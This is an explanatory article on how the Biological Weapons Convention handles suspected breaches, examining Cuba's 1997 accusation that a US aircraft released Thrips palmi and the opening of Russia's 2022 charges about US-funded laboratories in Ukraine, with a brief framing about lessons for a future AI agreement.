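# Disputed accusations under the Biological Weapons Convention: Cuba in 1997, Russia in 2022, and what they imply for an agreement on AI

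## What can a state do under the Biological Weapons Convention if it suspects a breach?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is a treaty that bans biological weapons, meaning germs, other living agents and natural poisons intended for hostile use. It opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. By May 2025 it had 189 states parties (states bound by the treaty). The BWC filled a gap in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed the use of such weapons in war but, as the International Committee of the Red Cross explains in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, left states free to develop, produce and stockpile them.

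The BWC has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for a meeting of all states parties under Article V, or it can complain to the United Nations Security Council under Article VI. Two states have called an Article V meeting. Cuba did so in 1997, after accusing the United States of releasing a crop pest from an aircraft. Russia did so in 2022, after accusing the United States of running military biological work in Ukraine, and then lodged the only Article VI complaint in the treaty's history. Neither dispute ended in an agreed finding.

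Both cases are relevant to any treaty whose members cannot easily check on one another, and a future agreement on AI might well be one. Governments sometimes accuse a rival mainly to influence an audience. Such an accusation may be true or false, so a treaty needs some way to find out.

### What Article I bans

Article I bans states parties from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins (poisons made by living things) unless both the kind and the amount are justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". "Prophylactic" means intended to prevent disease. The article also bans any weapon, device or delivery system designed to spread these agents and toxins in war or for another hostile purpose.

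The treaty has no list of forbidden organisms, so whether material is lawful depends on its purpose and on whether its type and amount fit that purpose. A laboratory may lawfully grow the anthrax bacterium to test a vaccine, but its state is in breach if the same staff grow the same strain in the same vessels to fill a bomb. The amount can give a clue, since a vaccine trial needs far less material than an arsenal, but early work looks much alike in both cases. A team that measures how long a virus survives in a fine spray could be designing a mask filter or a weapon. Article I also does not contain the word "research", so it is unclear when a line of study becomes forbidden development.

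States parties have filled in some of the detail at review conferences, where they meet about every five years to assess the treaty and agree how to apply its articles. In the BWC Third Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992), which records the September 1991 conference, they reaffirmed that the ban covers agents harmful to plants and animals as well as to humans. They also declared that open-air experiments with harmful agents are inconsistent with Article I unless a peaceful purpose justifies them. Article I does not mention the use of biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol already prohibited. States parties agreed in the fourth BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1996) that any use of biological agents for other than peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I".

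A test of purpose is hard to apply from outside. Satellite photographs, contracts and shipping records can show that a laboratory exists, who pays for it and what it buys, but they seldom show what the work is for. Under Article X, states parties also commit themselves to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of biology, so foreign funding for a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens can look suspicious but does not prove either a breach or compliance. In a 1991 newsletter of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Bas ter Haar pointed to the conceptual difficulty of verifying the BWC.

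### Consultation under Article V

Under Article V, states parties promise to consult each other and work together on "any problems which may arise" with the treaty's objective or application. They may also do this through "appropriate international procedures" within the United Nations.

In *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (2023), the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders traces the wording of Article V to the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor. Parties to that treaty may verify compliance by their own means, with another party's help, or through UN procedures. The negotiators of the BWC borrowed some of the phrasing but left out verification. The clause they wrote is also broader. It covers "any problems", so a state can raise a concern under it without alleging that anyone has broken the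 treaty.

Article V does not provide for a meeting, a deadline or a rule for reaching a decision. States parties added all of these at the review conferences of 1980, 1986 and 1991. Those agreements are politically binding but did not amend the treaty.

| Element of the procedure | Origin |
| --- | --- |
| Duty to consult and cooperate; option of using UN procedures | Article V itself |
| Right to request a consultative meeting at expert level, open to all states parties | Review conference of 1980 |
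| Prompt meeting on request; specialised assistance through the UN | Review conference of 1986, reaffirmed in 1991 |
| Informal meeting within 30 days, formal meeting within 60 days | Review conference of 1991 |
| Decisions under the review conferences' own rule 28 | Review conference of 1991 |
| Promise of a "specific, timely response" to any alleged breach | Review conference of 1991 |

A dispute would normally begin with private talks, though these are optional. Under the 1991 agreement, bilateral or other consultations "could" come before a formal meeting if the states involved agree to them. The talks can consist of just an exchange of diplomatic notes, and Zanders points out that the governments need not report back to the other states parties. This privacy is useful when both sides want to end the dispute quietly, but if the talks fail, the other states parties may know little about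 what either side asked or answered.

If the talks don't satisfy the accusing state, or it prefers to skip them, it can request a formal consultative meeting. The request goes to Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which keep the treaty's records as its depositaries. They must inform all states parties immediately. Within 30 days of receiving the request, they must convene an informal meeting where interested states discuss arrangements for the formal one. The formal meeting must take place within 60 days of the depositaries receiving the request.

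These deadlines cover only when the meeting starts. States parties set no deadline for it to reach a conclusion and did not define how soon a "timely" response must come. They also made no special provision for a dispute in which a depositary is the accuser or the accused.

The formal meeting may consider any problem with the treaty's objective or application. It may suggest ways to clarify whatever remains ambiguous, with the help of technical experts, and it may start procedures within the UN. States parties promised in 1991 to cooperate with the meeting, but they did not give it the power to enter a laboratory, demand documents or question witnesses, so it relies on the evidence that the two sides and other states choose to provide.

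For decisions, the 1991 conference referred to rule 28 of the review conferences' rules of procedure, which Zanders says governs decisions when consensus is lacking. This suggests that the rule's drafters foresaw deadlock. In practice, states parties decide matters of substance by consensus. Zanders holds that a consultative meeting can resolve a dispute only if every participant, including the accuser and the accused, agrees to the conclusion. An accused state can therefore block a finding of guilt, and its accuser can block a finding that clears it. Jozef Goldblat, an expert on disarmament law, had warned in 1972 that consultation would not work between hostile states.

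A state that fails to persuade the meeting can still seek specialised assistance through the UN, because the 1991 agreement allows "any State party" to do so, not only the meeting as a whole. If the state alleges that someone has used a biological weapon, this assistance can include the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which allows the UN Secretary-General to send experts to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons.

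Some delegations wanted much more than this in 1991. Chile, Panama, Peru and Venezuela proposed that any state party should have the right to ask the Secretary-General for a fact-finding inquiry into a compliance concern, and that the others should have to cooperate. Such inquiries could have covered suspicious laboratories as well as the use of weapons. Italy wanted to add that consultations might lead to sanctions after a serious breach. The final declaration included neither proposal.

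### The yearly reports

Article V is also the basis for the confidence-building measures, yearly reports in which states describe their laboratories and biological activities. States parties introduced them in 1986 to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". According to a background paper for the BWC Ninth Review Conference, representatives of 39 states parties worked out the format at an expert meeting in the spring of 1987.

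The 1991 conference enlarged the scheme and labelled its parts A to G. States report their research centres, laboratories and any national biological defence programme on Form A. Form B covers outbreaks of infectious disease and similar events caused by toxins. Forms C and D cover the publication of research and contacts between scientists, and Form E covers national legislation. States declare their past offensive and defensive programmes on Form F and their vaccine factories on Form G. The reports are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year.

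In principle, an accuser can compare its suspicions with these reports, and an accused state can point to an earlier public declaration of the work in question. But the reports have limited value as evidence, because nobody verifies them and the states parties have no joint procedure for analysing them. Participation has grown, but Zanders counts only 99 reports from 184 states parties in 2022, or just under 54 per cent. The contents stay confidential unless the reporting state agrees to publish them, so most outside scientists cannot check them.

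States parties could have strengthened these measures. At the 1991 conference, the Soviet delegation supported making them politically or legally binding. Hungary noted that some states were ready to open their declared facilities to one another so that visitors could check the national reports on site, and suggested that this might become a measure for all states parties. The system still relies on what each state reports about itself.

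### The complaint to the Security Council under Article VI

Article VI applies when a state party "finds", rather than merely suspects, that another is breaching its obligations. It "may lodge a complaint" with the Security Council, which should include "all possible evidence confirming its validity" and a request that the Council consider it. Under the article's second paragraph, every state party undertakes to cooperate in any investigation that the Council "may initiate" on the basis of the complaint.

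Before a state complains to the UN Security Council, it must find a breach, and it makes this finding by itself, usually without access to the place it suspects. The treaty sets no standard of proof, and no one is responsible for checking whether the evidence is good enough before the complaint goes forward. The Council "may" investigate, but it can also debate the complaint and drop it, or do nothing. The accused state's duty to cooperate begins only once the Council has opened an investigation.

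Under Article VI, a state has to commit itself to a finding of breach before it complains. In most systems for handling complaints, a reasonable suspicion is enough to ask for an inquiry, and the finding comes at the end. The Article VI rule gives a cautious government with incomplete evidence a reason to hold back, while a government that cares little whether its evidence is sound risks only embarrassment if other states say it is not.

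In 1991 the states parties stressed that states should use Article VI in good faith when they complain to the Security Council. They also invited the Council to consider any complaint immediately and to take whatever measures it thought necessary to investigate. By 2006 they were also inviting the Council to ask the Secretary-General to investigate an allegation of use, if it saw the need. The BWC Seventh Review Conference's *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011) reproduces that text. The Council does not have to accept these invitations, because a meeting of BWC members has no authority over it. The states parties also set no penalty for a complaint made in bad faith.

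The treaty does not require a state to consult under Article V before it complains to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The closest thing to a prescribed order is the 1996 BWC Review Conference's recommendation that a state party which identifies a problem should "as a rule" use the consultation procedures to resolve it. A state may go to the Council straight away, or after a consultative meeting has ended without a conclusion.

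Any UN member can bring a threat to international peace before the Security Council under the UN Charter, whether or not it belongs to the BWC. Article VI mainly adds the parties' promise to cooperate with an investigation, which matters only if the Council decides to open one.

### How the Council votes

The UN Security Council has fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, any decision needs at least nine votes in favour. Nine votes are enough on a procedural matter, but on a matter of substance any permanent member can veto a proposal by voting against it, even if the other fourteen members support it. By long practice, a permanent member's abstention does not count as a veto.

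A Security Council decision to investigate counts as a substantive matter, so a permanent member can veto it. In 1945, the governments that sponsored the UN's founding conference explained that no single member could stop the Council from discussing a dispute, but that a decision to investigate might begin a chain of events that ended in enforcement, so the veto had to apply from that point on. The Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but Council members have rarely applied that rule.

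All three depositaries of the BWC are permanent members of the UN Security Council, so each can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. A permanent member that makes an accusation still needs nine votes for an investigation, and its rivals on the Council can veto it.

The Soviet case suggests that the prospect of a veto discouraged even governments with a strong complaint. In February 1991 the United States declared that the Soviet Union was violating the BWC. The charge was correct, as the Soviet Union was running a large secret weapons programme. The review conference that September recorded "grave doubt" among some states parties about compliance, and noted that efforts to resolve the problem had failed. Yet no state lodged an Article VI complaint, and the 1996 conference noted that the article was still unused. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, could have vetoed any investigation.

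When Britain put forward its draft treaty in July 1969, it attached a draft resolution for the Security Council. In it, the Council would have asked the Secretary-General to make arrangements for investigating complaints without delay, and declared itself ready to consider them urgently. The resolution would have left the veto in place, but some of the machinery for an inquiry would have existed before any dispute began. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 without the resolution. When a complaint arrives, the Council therefore has to decide from scratch whether to investigate, who should do it and with what powers, after its members have already taken sides.

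### Why there is no inspectorate

States parties tried to add inspections to the BWC. In 1991 they set up a group of government experts to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint". The experts were to consider, among other things, whether each measure could distinguish prohibited from permitted activities, whether it could resolve ambiguities about compliance, and how it would affect commercial secrets. They met four times in 1992 and 1993 and circulated their report in September 1993. A special conference a year later created the Ad Hoc Group, a negotiating body open to all states parties, which drafted a protocol to supplement the treaty. Under the draft, a new international organisation would have employed inspectors to visit declared facilities and investigate suspect ones.

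Progress was slow, and where delegations disagreed, they left their rival wordings in the text in square brackets. In one draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, a clause on past defensive work had June 1925, January 1946 and March 1975 as alternative starting dates. The first is the date of the Geneva Protocol and the last is when the BWC came into force, so a state might have to account for up to fifty more years of its history, depending on which date was chosen. By early 2001 delegations were still far apart on export controls and on how much inspectors should be able to see during a visit. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

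The next review conference adjourned in December 2001 without agreement. When the BWC Fifth Review Conference (2002) resumed the following November, states parties settled for three annual one-week meetings to discuss ways of strengthening the treaty and promote "common understanding and effective action". In 2018, a BWC Meeting of Experts still had "possible additional legal measures" on its agenda.

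## What did Cuba accuse the United States of in 1997, and why was there no finding?

Zanders and Hart note in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that Cuba made the first formal use of the BWC's consultation procedure in the summer of 1997, while the Ad Hoc Group was still drafting its protocol on inspections. Cuba charged that a United States government aircraft had released *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect about a millimetre long, over the province of Matanzas in October 1996. The consultation lasted about six months and confirmed that the aircraft had crossed Cuba and that the insects were there, but the states parties reached no conclusion on whether the flight had caused the infestation.

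### The flight and the infestation

Cuba made its accusation in a diplomatic note, which the United Nations published as *Note verbale dated 28 April 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba* (1997). The Militant, a socialist newspaper, reprinted the text. By Cuba's account, a Cuban airliner was flying at 9,000 feet, about 25 to 30 kilometres south of Varadero, at 10.08 am on 21 October 1996. Its crew saw a single-engined aircraft about 1,000 feet above them, heading south and releasing about seven bursts of white or greyish mist. The airliner's pilot reported this at once. A Cuban air traffic controller radioed the other aircraft to ask whether it had a technical problem, and its pilot answered "No". Cuba kept a recording of the exchange.

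The other aircraft was an S2R, a crop-spraying plane with the United States registration N3093M. The State Department used it to destroy drug crops. It had taken off from Patrick Air Force Base in Florida and was flying over Cuba with permission, on its way to Grand Cayman and then Colombia.

On 18 December 1996 the first signs of thrips appeared in potato fields at the Lenin State Horticultural Farm in Matanzas. A Cuban quarantine laboratory confirmed on 14 February 1997 that the insect was *Thrips palmi*, an Asian species new to the country, which attacks almost every crop and can carry plant viruses. By late April it had spread through nearly all of Matanzas and La Habana provinces and had reached parts of Cienfuegos, Pinar del Río and the Isle of Youth. Pesticides had done little to stop it. Cuba put the losses at one state farm at 20,000 tons of potatoes, cucumbers and other crops (Schlein,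 1997, *Cuba / US Biological*, Voice of America).

Cuba claimed to have "reliable evidence" that it had "once again been the target of biological aggression". Cuban officials had made 12 such allegations since 1962, about diseases of people, livestock, sugar cane and tobacco, according to Tamayo, who covered the subject for the *Miami Herald* in 1999. Cuba had some reason to be suspicious, because the CIA had plotted in the 1960s to poison Fidel Castro.

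### Smoke, fuel and an empty tank

Cuba first complained to the United States on 26 December 1996, before it had identified the insect, and asked it to explain the incident in the air. The United States replied that its pilot had seen the airliner below him and, unsure whether its crew had seen him, had switched on his smoke generator to mark his position. It said that the smoke had vanished and that no liquid had left the aircraft.

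Accounts differ on when the United States sent this reply. Zanders, in an article on his website, The Trench (2022), describes it as a note dated 2 February 1997. Cuba said that the United States Interests Section, which represented Washington in Havana, delivered it on 12 February. VERTIC, an independent research group on treaty verification, gives the same date in *Cuba BW allegations* (1997). The safer delivery date is 12 February, because Cuba received the note and recorded the date within three months. Washington may have dated the note ten days earlier, but neither account confirms this.

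On 6 May, after Cuba's charge had gone to the UN, the State Department added that all small aircraft of this type in United States service had smoke generators. It also said that the spraying system did not work on long flights, because the pesticide tank was carrying extra fuel. By August the spokesman for the American mission in Geneva was going further, saying that the aircraft had no spraying equipment on board, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cuba Accuses U.S. of Waging Bug Warfare*.

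Cuba's ambassador to the UN answered the May statement with a technical paper, *Letter dated 26 June 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Cuba* (Rodríguez Parrilla, 1997). He argued that no international aviation rule provides for marking a position with smoke. The aircraft was flying under instrument rules, which make the air traffic controller responsible for keeping aircraft apart, but the ambassador said its pilot had neither told the controller that he was worried about the airliner nor reported the encounter after landing. Reference works such as *Jane's All the World's Aircraft* did not list a smoke generator as standard equipment on this model. Cuba had already cited the Cuban airliner's pilot, who had once flown spraying aircraft and insisted that he had not seen smoke.

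The hardest of these points for the United States to explain is that the pilot did not report any risk of collision. A pilot who feared one would normally have told the controller, and this pilot had an obvious chance when the controller called him. But his "No" does not contradict the American account, because the controller had asked about technical problems, and a deliberate puff of smoke is not one. A list of standard equipment shows only what the manufacturer fits, and the State Department may have added other equipment later.

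The argument about fuel is weaker. Rodríguez Parrilla calculated that the main tanks held 863 litres, enough for about six and a half hours and 1,300 kilometres. The trip to Grand Cayman took five and a half hours and covered 1,100 kilometres, so he argued that the aircraft did not need fuel in its spray tank. His figures leave a reserve of about an hour, and a cautious pilot flying a single-engined aircraft over the sea might well have wanted more.

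Cuba also pointed out that the flight request described a "ferry flight", meaning one without a payload, and concluded that the spray tank was empty. This undermines the American statement that the tank held fuel, but an empty tank could not have held insects either. Rodríguez Parrilla then suggested that someone could have divided the tank between fuel and another substance, but he offered no evidence that anyone had.

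### Could the aircraft have brought the insects?

Even if the pilot released something other than smoke, Cuba still had to connect it with the thrips, and it relied mainly on timing to do so. Cuban pest specialists estimated from the number of insects on the farm that the infestation was three or four generations old on 18 December. A generation takes 15 to 21 days, depending on the host plant, and Cuba counted back to a start around 21 October.

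Those figures allow a much wider range of dates, from 25 September (four long generations) to 3 November (three short ones). The flight falls within these nearly six weeks, but so would many other possible sources, such as a shipment of seedlings. The estimate also depends on the initial number of insects, which Cuba did not give, because a larger founding group reaches a given density sooner.

Another difficulty is that, by Cuba's account, the farm sowed the potatoes 38 days before the thrips appeared, or around 10 November, some 20 days after the flight. Any insects that fell on 21 October must have lived on other plants first. They could have, because *Thrips palmi* also feeds on weeds and many other crops. But Cuba did not say what was growing on or near the farm in October, or whether anyone had found thrips there.

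The insect may also have arrived well before anyone noticed it. Cuba described *Thrips palmi* as difficult to identify and unknown to most Cuban specialists, and the quarantine laboratory took eight weeks to confirm the species.

Cuba estimated that insects from the aircraft would most probably have infested an area reaching 15 to 20 kilometres west of the air corridor and 20 to 25 kilometres east of it, and said the actual outbreaks matched this area. The match is weak evidence because Cuba drew the boundaries after it knew where the outbreaks were. It also did not explain how it had worked out the boundaries or report the wind at the time, and it treated the whole of Matanzas as a probable zone of infection.

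Cuba had a better argument, based on where the outbreak began. Since 1985 the insect had spread to parts of the Caribbean, including Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica, which are all nearer to eastern Cuba than to the rest of the island. Cuba argued that a natural invasion should therefore have begun in the east, but the outbreak started more than 600 kilometres from there. At the end of April 1997 the eastern and central provinces were still free of the pest.

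This reasoning holds only if the insect travelled on its own from those three countries. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (1997), a Harvard Sussex Program quarterly on chemical and biological weapons, reported that American newspapers had speculated that wind carried it from Haiti, Jamaica or the Bahamas. The Bahamas stretch along Cuba's northern side, so insects from there need not have landed in the east. Michael Parrella, who chaired the entomology department at the University of California, Davis, told the Los Angeles Times that the pest was widespread in the Caribbean and Central America. He said that it often reached new areas in plant material and that hurricanes could also carry it.

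Cuba's own note supports the trade explanation, because it describes the insect as spreading mostly when people move seedlings, fruit, other plant material and topsoil. Such goods can enter a country through any port or airport, so a first outbreak in the west would not be strange. By late April 1997 the insect had also reached the Isle of Youth, off the south-western coast, and Cuba did not claim that an aircraft had taken it there.

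It is also unclear whether the insects could have survived a release from the aircraft's height of about 10,000 feet (3,000 metres). Cuba conceded that this did not seem the best height for spreading biological agents, but said that Americans had experimented with releases from even higher. It added that the insect, especially as a larva, was hardy enough to survive, but reported no experiment of its own to test this. Larvae that hardy would also be more likely to survive being carried by the wind, which would make natural spread more plausible.

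Raymond Zilinskas, a microbiologist at the Monterey Institute of International Studies who had served on two UN inspection missions to Iraq, published the fullest independent assessment in 1999. His article in *Critical Reviews in Microbiology* covers all 12 Cuban allegations, including this one. Tamayo reports that he thought the allegations were impossible to disprove, but judged an American attack unlikely in every case and nature or trade the most probable cause. Most of the diseases and pests were already in neighbouring countries and could easily have reached Cuba with travellers, ships, aircraft or the wind.

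Zilinskas did not travel to Cuba and worked from official documents, Castro's speeches and Cuban reports to the UN, which limited what he could establish about any single outbreak. Cuba was partly responsible for this because, by his account, it had never published the most basic scientific data behind its charges. He also observed that only one Cuban scientist, the head of the country's Tropical Medicine Institute, had publicly endorsed the charges. The evidence on *Thrips palmi* is consistent with his general conclusion. The timing fits Cuba's story but is too imprecise to support it strongly, and the insect could have entered the country in several ordinary ways.

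### Do insects count as biological weapons?

The accusation also raised a legal problem, because the BWC covers germs and toxins that harm plants but does not mention infestation, and a thrips damages a crop by feeding on it. In The Trench, Zanders traces this gap to the treaty's drafting. Britain's draft of July 1969 would have banned the hostile use of agents that cause death or disease "by infection or infestation". When the negotiators later removed the ban on use from that article, they also removed the reference to infestation.

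There were arguments that the treaty covered insects. Cuba cited a February 1996 report from the Federation of American Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, which listed *Thrips palmi* among the invertebrates that the treaty might cover. It also submitted a paper on the insect, *Unlisted pathogens relevant to the Convention*, to the Ad Hoc Group. According to The CBW Conventions Bulletin, the State Department apparently accepted that plant-eating insects were biological agents under the BWC when it dismissed the charge in May 1997.

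Some governments still had reservations about whether a deliberate release of insects would break the convention. They agreed to hear Cuba without prejudice to that question, which let the consultation go ahead, but the states parties never decided it. Zanders counts the United States among these governments and quotes its view that the meeting was "not a gathering to define the convention".

### The meeting in Geneva

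Cuba tried several other channels before it turned to Article V. The dates in the table come mainly from Zanders, except the date of the first American reply.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 26 December 1996 | Cuba complains to the United States |
| 12 February 1997 | The United States delivers its first reply |
| Late March | Cuba reports the pest to the UN and asks the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) for help |
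| 28 April | Cuba sends its full charge to the UN Secretary-General |
| 6 May | The State Department rejects the charge as disinformation |
| 13 May | Cuba raises the matter in the UN Disarmament Commission, which takes no action |
| 26 June | Cuba sends its technical rebuttal |
| 30 June | Cuba asks Russia, as a depositary, to convene a consultative meeting |
| 31 July | Interested states hold the informal meeting |
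| 25–27 August | States parties hold the formal meeting |
| 27 September | Deadline for written observations |
| 15 December | The chairman reports to all states parties |

The FAO agreed to a $176,000 technical assistance project to fight the insect but did not address who was to blame.

The formal meeting was held in private. The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) lists 81 participating states parties, more than the 74 or 75 that other accounts give. Ian Soutar, a British ambassador, chaired the meeting, with six vice-chairs from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia. Together they formed the bureau, the small committee that ran the process. Because Britain was a close ally of the United States, it helped that the bureau also included governments that were not. UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations*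 (2022) credits the vice-chairs' geographical spread with giving the process legitimacy.

Cuba and the United States each had 30 minutes to present their case. Both then made a further statement, and other delegations joined the discussion. Zanders concludes from the surviving records that all the argument took place on the first of the three days. The bureau met on the second day and reported back on the third. This was very little time to examine flight data, spraying equipment and the breeding of an insect that was probably unfamiliar to most of the diplomats.

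On the first day, Cuba asked the meeting to create a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that it had already supplied enough facts to dispel them. The meeting did not act on the request, and Schlein reported that delegates saw no need for a field investigation at that point.

Delegations disagreed about whether they had finished their work. Some thought the meeting had not had time to resolve every ambiguity. Others held that states parties had met their duty to consult simply by holding the meeting. As a compromise, the meeting invited governments to send written observations, including comments from their technical experts, by 27 September. The bureau would stay in office, try to clarify whatever remained open and report by the end of the year.

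Soutar told reporters the meeting had verified that the flight took place at the date and time Cuba gave, and that Cuba had suffered a considerable infestation. He said the meeting had not been able to draw "a direct causal link" between the two. Both governments presented this as a good result. Cuba's deputy foreign minister, María de los Ángeles Flores, said her government was satisfied with how the meeting had handled the complaint. Donald Mahley, the head of the American delegation, said nobody had challenged the information he presented.

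Some of the press wrongly reported that the meeting had reached a verdict. The British magazine Farmers Weekly headlined its story *UN dismisses Cubas bio-warfare claims* (1997), but the states parties were still waiting for written comments.

### The written observations and Soutar's letter

Zanders says 12 states sent in observations, while UNIDIR counts 13. Lentzos and Littlewood (2022) summarise the states' views, drawing on a 2011 analysis by the arms control researcher Jonathan Tucker. Eight states, including Canada and other American allies, saw no link between the flight and the infestation. China and Vietnam found it impossible to decide, and only North Korea supported Cuba. These add up to 11, so the summary leaves out the view of at least one state.

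Tamayo describes the first ten of these states as a "review panel" of eight Western countries, China and Vietnam. The meeting set up no such panel, so he was probably referring to governments that had sent in comments. Those governments were giving national opinions, not acting as neutral judges.

The eight governments that rejected the link had political reasons to side with the United States, just as North Korea had to side with Cuba. The answers from China and Vietnam are more informative because both had communist governments, as Cuba did, and could easily have backed it if they had found the evidence convincing. Their doubt suggests that Cuba had failed to persuade even sympathetic governments, though it does not clear the United States.

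The bureau let Cuba and the United States comment on the observations in a second round of written argument. It met on 7 October, 27 November and 15 December. After the last meeting, in a letter dated 15 December, Soutar told all states parties that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion" about Cuba's concerns. His reasons included the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time. Lentzos and Littlewood mention another reason, the lack of detailed information.

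The formal meeting opened ten months after the flight, a delay that mattered because it was long enough for roughly fifteen to twenty generations of thrips. Nobody had taken samples from the air or from the aircraft. The bureau had no inspectors who could visit the farm or examine the aircraft, so it depended on what the two governments and the other states parties sent it. States parties customarily sought consensus for a finding, although the rules did not strictly require it, so opposition from either Cuba or the United States would probably have prevented a finding.

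Soutar nevertheless wrote that the process had met the requirements of Article V "in an impartial and transparent manner". He added that the experience showed how important it was for the negotiators in the Ad Hoc Group to produce an effective protocol as soon as possible.

### The tests that nobody requested

Zanders lists several lines of inquiry that the two governments could have pursued in 1997 but did not. The United States did not ask for an international investigation in Cuba or for an independent genetic analysis of the insects. Cuba did not challenge the United States to show that the aircraft's spraying system could not disperse insects or their eggs, and the United States did not address the point itself. Cuba also did not contest the American objection to an investigative mechanism or ask the UN Secretary-General to send experts.

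Genetic analysis could have compared the Cuban thrips with populations elsewhere in the Caribbean. A close match with insects from Haiti or Jamaica would have made natural spread or trade more likely, though someone could still have collected insects there and released them in Cuba. An unusual strain would have needed an explanation without proving an attack, because plants and soil can also carry insects long distances. Cuba had reported that its thrips attacked a wider range of plants than the scientific literature described, and the analysis might have shown whether they were a distinct strain.

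Other checks would have been simpler. Engineers could have inspected N3093M for a smoke generator and studied its maintenance records. Entomologists could have passed live larvae through the same spraying equipment and counted the survivors. If few or none had survived, Cuba's theory would have been much less plausible.

UNIDIR names the World Meteorological Organization and the FAO as UN bodies that Cuba could have approached for specialised help. Meteorologists could have estimated where particles released at 10,000 feet would have landed that morning, and FAO specialists could have looked for earlier signs of the insect and traced shipments of plants.

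We can only guess why neither government pressed for such tests. Cuba may have feared a result that would destroy its case. The United States may not have wanted to submit to an investigation because doing so would dignify a charge that its spokesman called "ridiculous."

### Did the meeting contain the quarrel?

Zanders accepts that the meeting failed to resolve the central question but argues that it worked well as "a conflict management process". Cuba and the United States more or less accepted that they disagreed and did not pursue the matter. Lentzos and Littlewood call the episode "underwhelming" but also think the procedure worked as intended, because it gave a state party a place to raise a compliance concern. Tucker writes that Cuba seemed satisfied just to have aired its allegations at a formal meeting. UNIDIR considers the exercise a procedural success and recommends reusing some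 of its features, such as the one-month limit for observations and the second round of comments.

Cuba made its case to dozens of governments, and the United States answered in person although it could have stayed away. Neither had to admit anything. After December 1997, Cuba did not request another meeting or lodge an Article VI complaint.

But a quiet ending can also leave a false charge in circulation. Zilinskas told Tamayo that such accusations gain publicity and seem plausible once governments bring them to the UN. He worried that some governments might then consider obtaining biological weapons of their own.

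It is also hard to tell how much the meeting calmed the dispute. Cuba had little to gain from taking its complaint further anyway, because the United States could have vetoed any Security Council investigation.

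## What did Russia allege about laboratories in Ukraine, and how did the 2022 consultative meeting answer?

Russia requested a formal consultative meeting on 29 June 2022, four months after it invaded Ukraine. No state had requested one since Cuba, whose complaint ended in December 1997. Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of doing military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Unlike Cuba, it did not claim that anyone had used a biological weapon. Nobody disputed that the laboratories existed or that the Pentagon had paid for work in them, so the argument was about the purpose of the work.

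### What the Pentagon paid for

The money came from the threat reduction programme, which the United States began in 1991, when the break-up of the Soviet Union left weapons depots and laboratories spread across 15 new states. According to Zanders, the programme dealt mainly with nuclear weapons at first and later with chemical and biological ones too. The United States also wanted to find civilian work for weapons scientists who had lost their income and might sell their knowledge abroad.

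Russia once took part in this work. In 1994 it set up a science centre in Moscow with the European Union, Japan and the United States to employ such people, and a similar centre operated in Kyiv. Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Moscow centre. *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (Quinn, 2022) reports that American diplomats reminded the 2022 meeting that Russia had benefited for years from the same kind of biological research and safety work, until it ended the cooperation in 2014.

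The work in Ukraine was based on an agreement that the US Department of Defense and the Ukrainian Ministry of Health signed on 29 August 2005. Its declared aim was to keep technology, pathogens and expertise away from anyone who might use them to make biological weapons. *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine*, by the US Congress's Congressional Research Service, describes cooperation that ranged from laboratory security to disease surveillance and pandemic response.

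The Russian Federation's *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022), a working paper for the meeting, cites a progress report from June 2019 that counted ten research and nine surveillance projects since 2008. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) describes several of them. Under project UP-1, scientists looked for tick-borne encephalitis virus and for rickettsiae, a group of bacteria, in insects and ticks in north-western Ukraine. UP-2 was a system for remotely monitoring cases of tularaemia and anthrax, and UP-8 was a study of how Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever and hantaviruses spread. Black & Veatch, an American engineering company, carried out much of the programme for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

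Russia called these pathogens potential weapons agents and complained that Ukraine had more pressing health problems, such as measles, rubella and tuberculosis. But an agreement meant to keep dangerous pathogens from people who want to make weapons would focus on those that could be used as weapons. The choice of diseases therefore fits the American account at least as well as the Russian one.

In a spring 2022 rebuttal, *The Kremlin's Allegations of Chemical and Biological Weapons Laboratories in Ukraine*, the State Department denied that the United States owned or operated any chemical or biological weapons laboratory in Ukraine. But a state could also breach the BWC by paying for weapons work in someone else's laboratory, so Russia did not need to show ownership. In its written questions, Russia told the United States that 30 laboratories had taken part in Pentagon-funded work by 2020,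 but told Ukraine that 46 were under American control.

### Earlier accusations, in Georgia and Ukraine

Russia had made similar charges for years. Zanders thinks the campaign probably began in Georgia in early 2008, some months before Russia invaded. It grew after 2011, when a public health laboratory built with American money opened outside Tbilisi. The laboratory was later named after Richard Lugar, an American senator and one of the main sponsors of the threat reduction programme. In 2012 a Georgian news site reported that the head of Russia's public health agency had accused Georgia of sabotaging Russia with swine fever.

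Georgia tried to answer by opening the Lugar centre to a "peer review transparency visit", and in December 2018 it and Germany submitted a paper about the visit to BWC members. Zanders says that Russia continued to spread disinformation about the centre, including about Georgia's efforts at openness.

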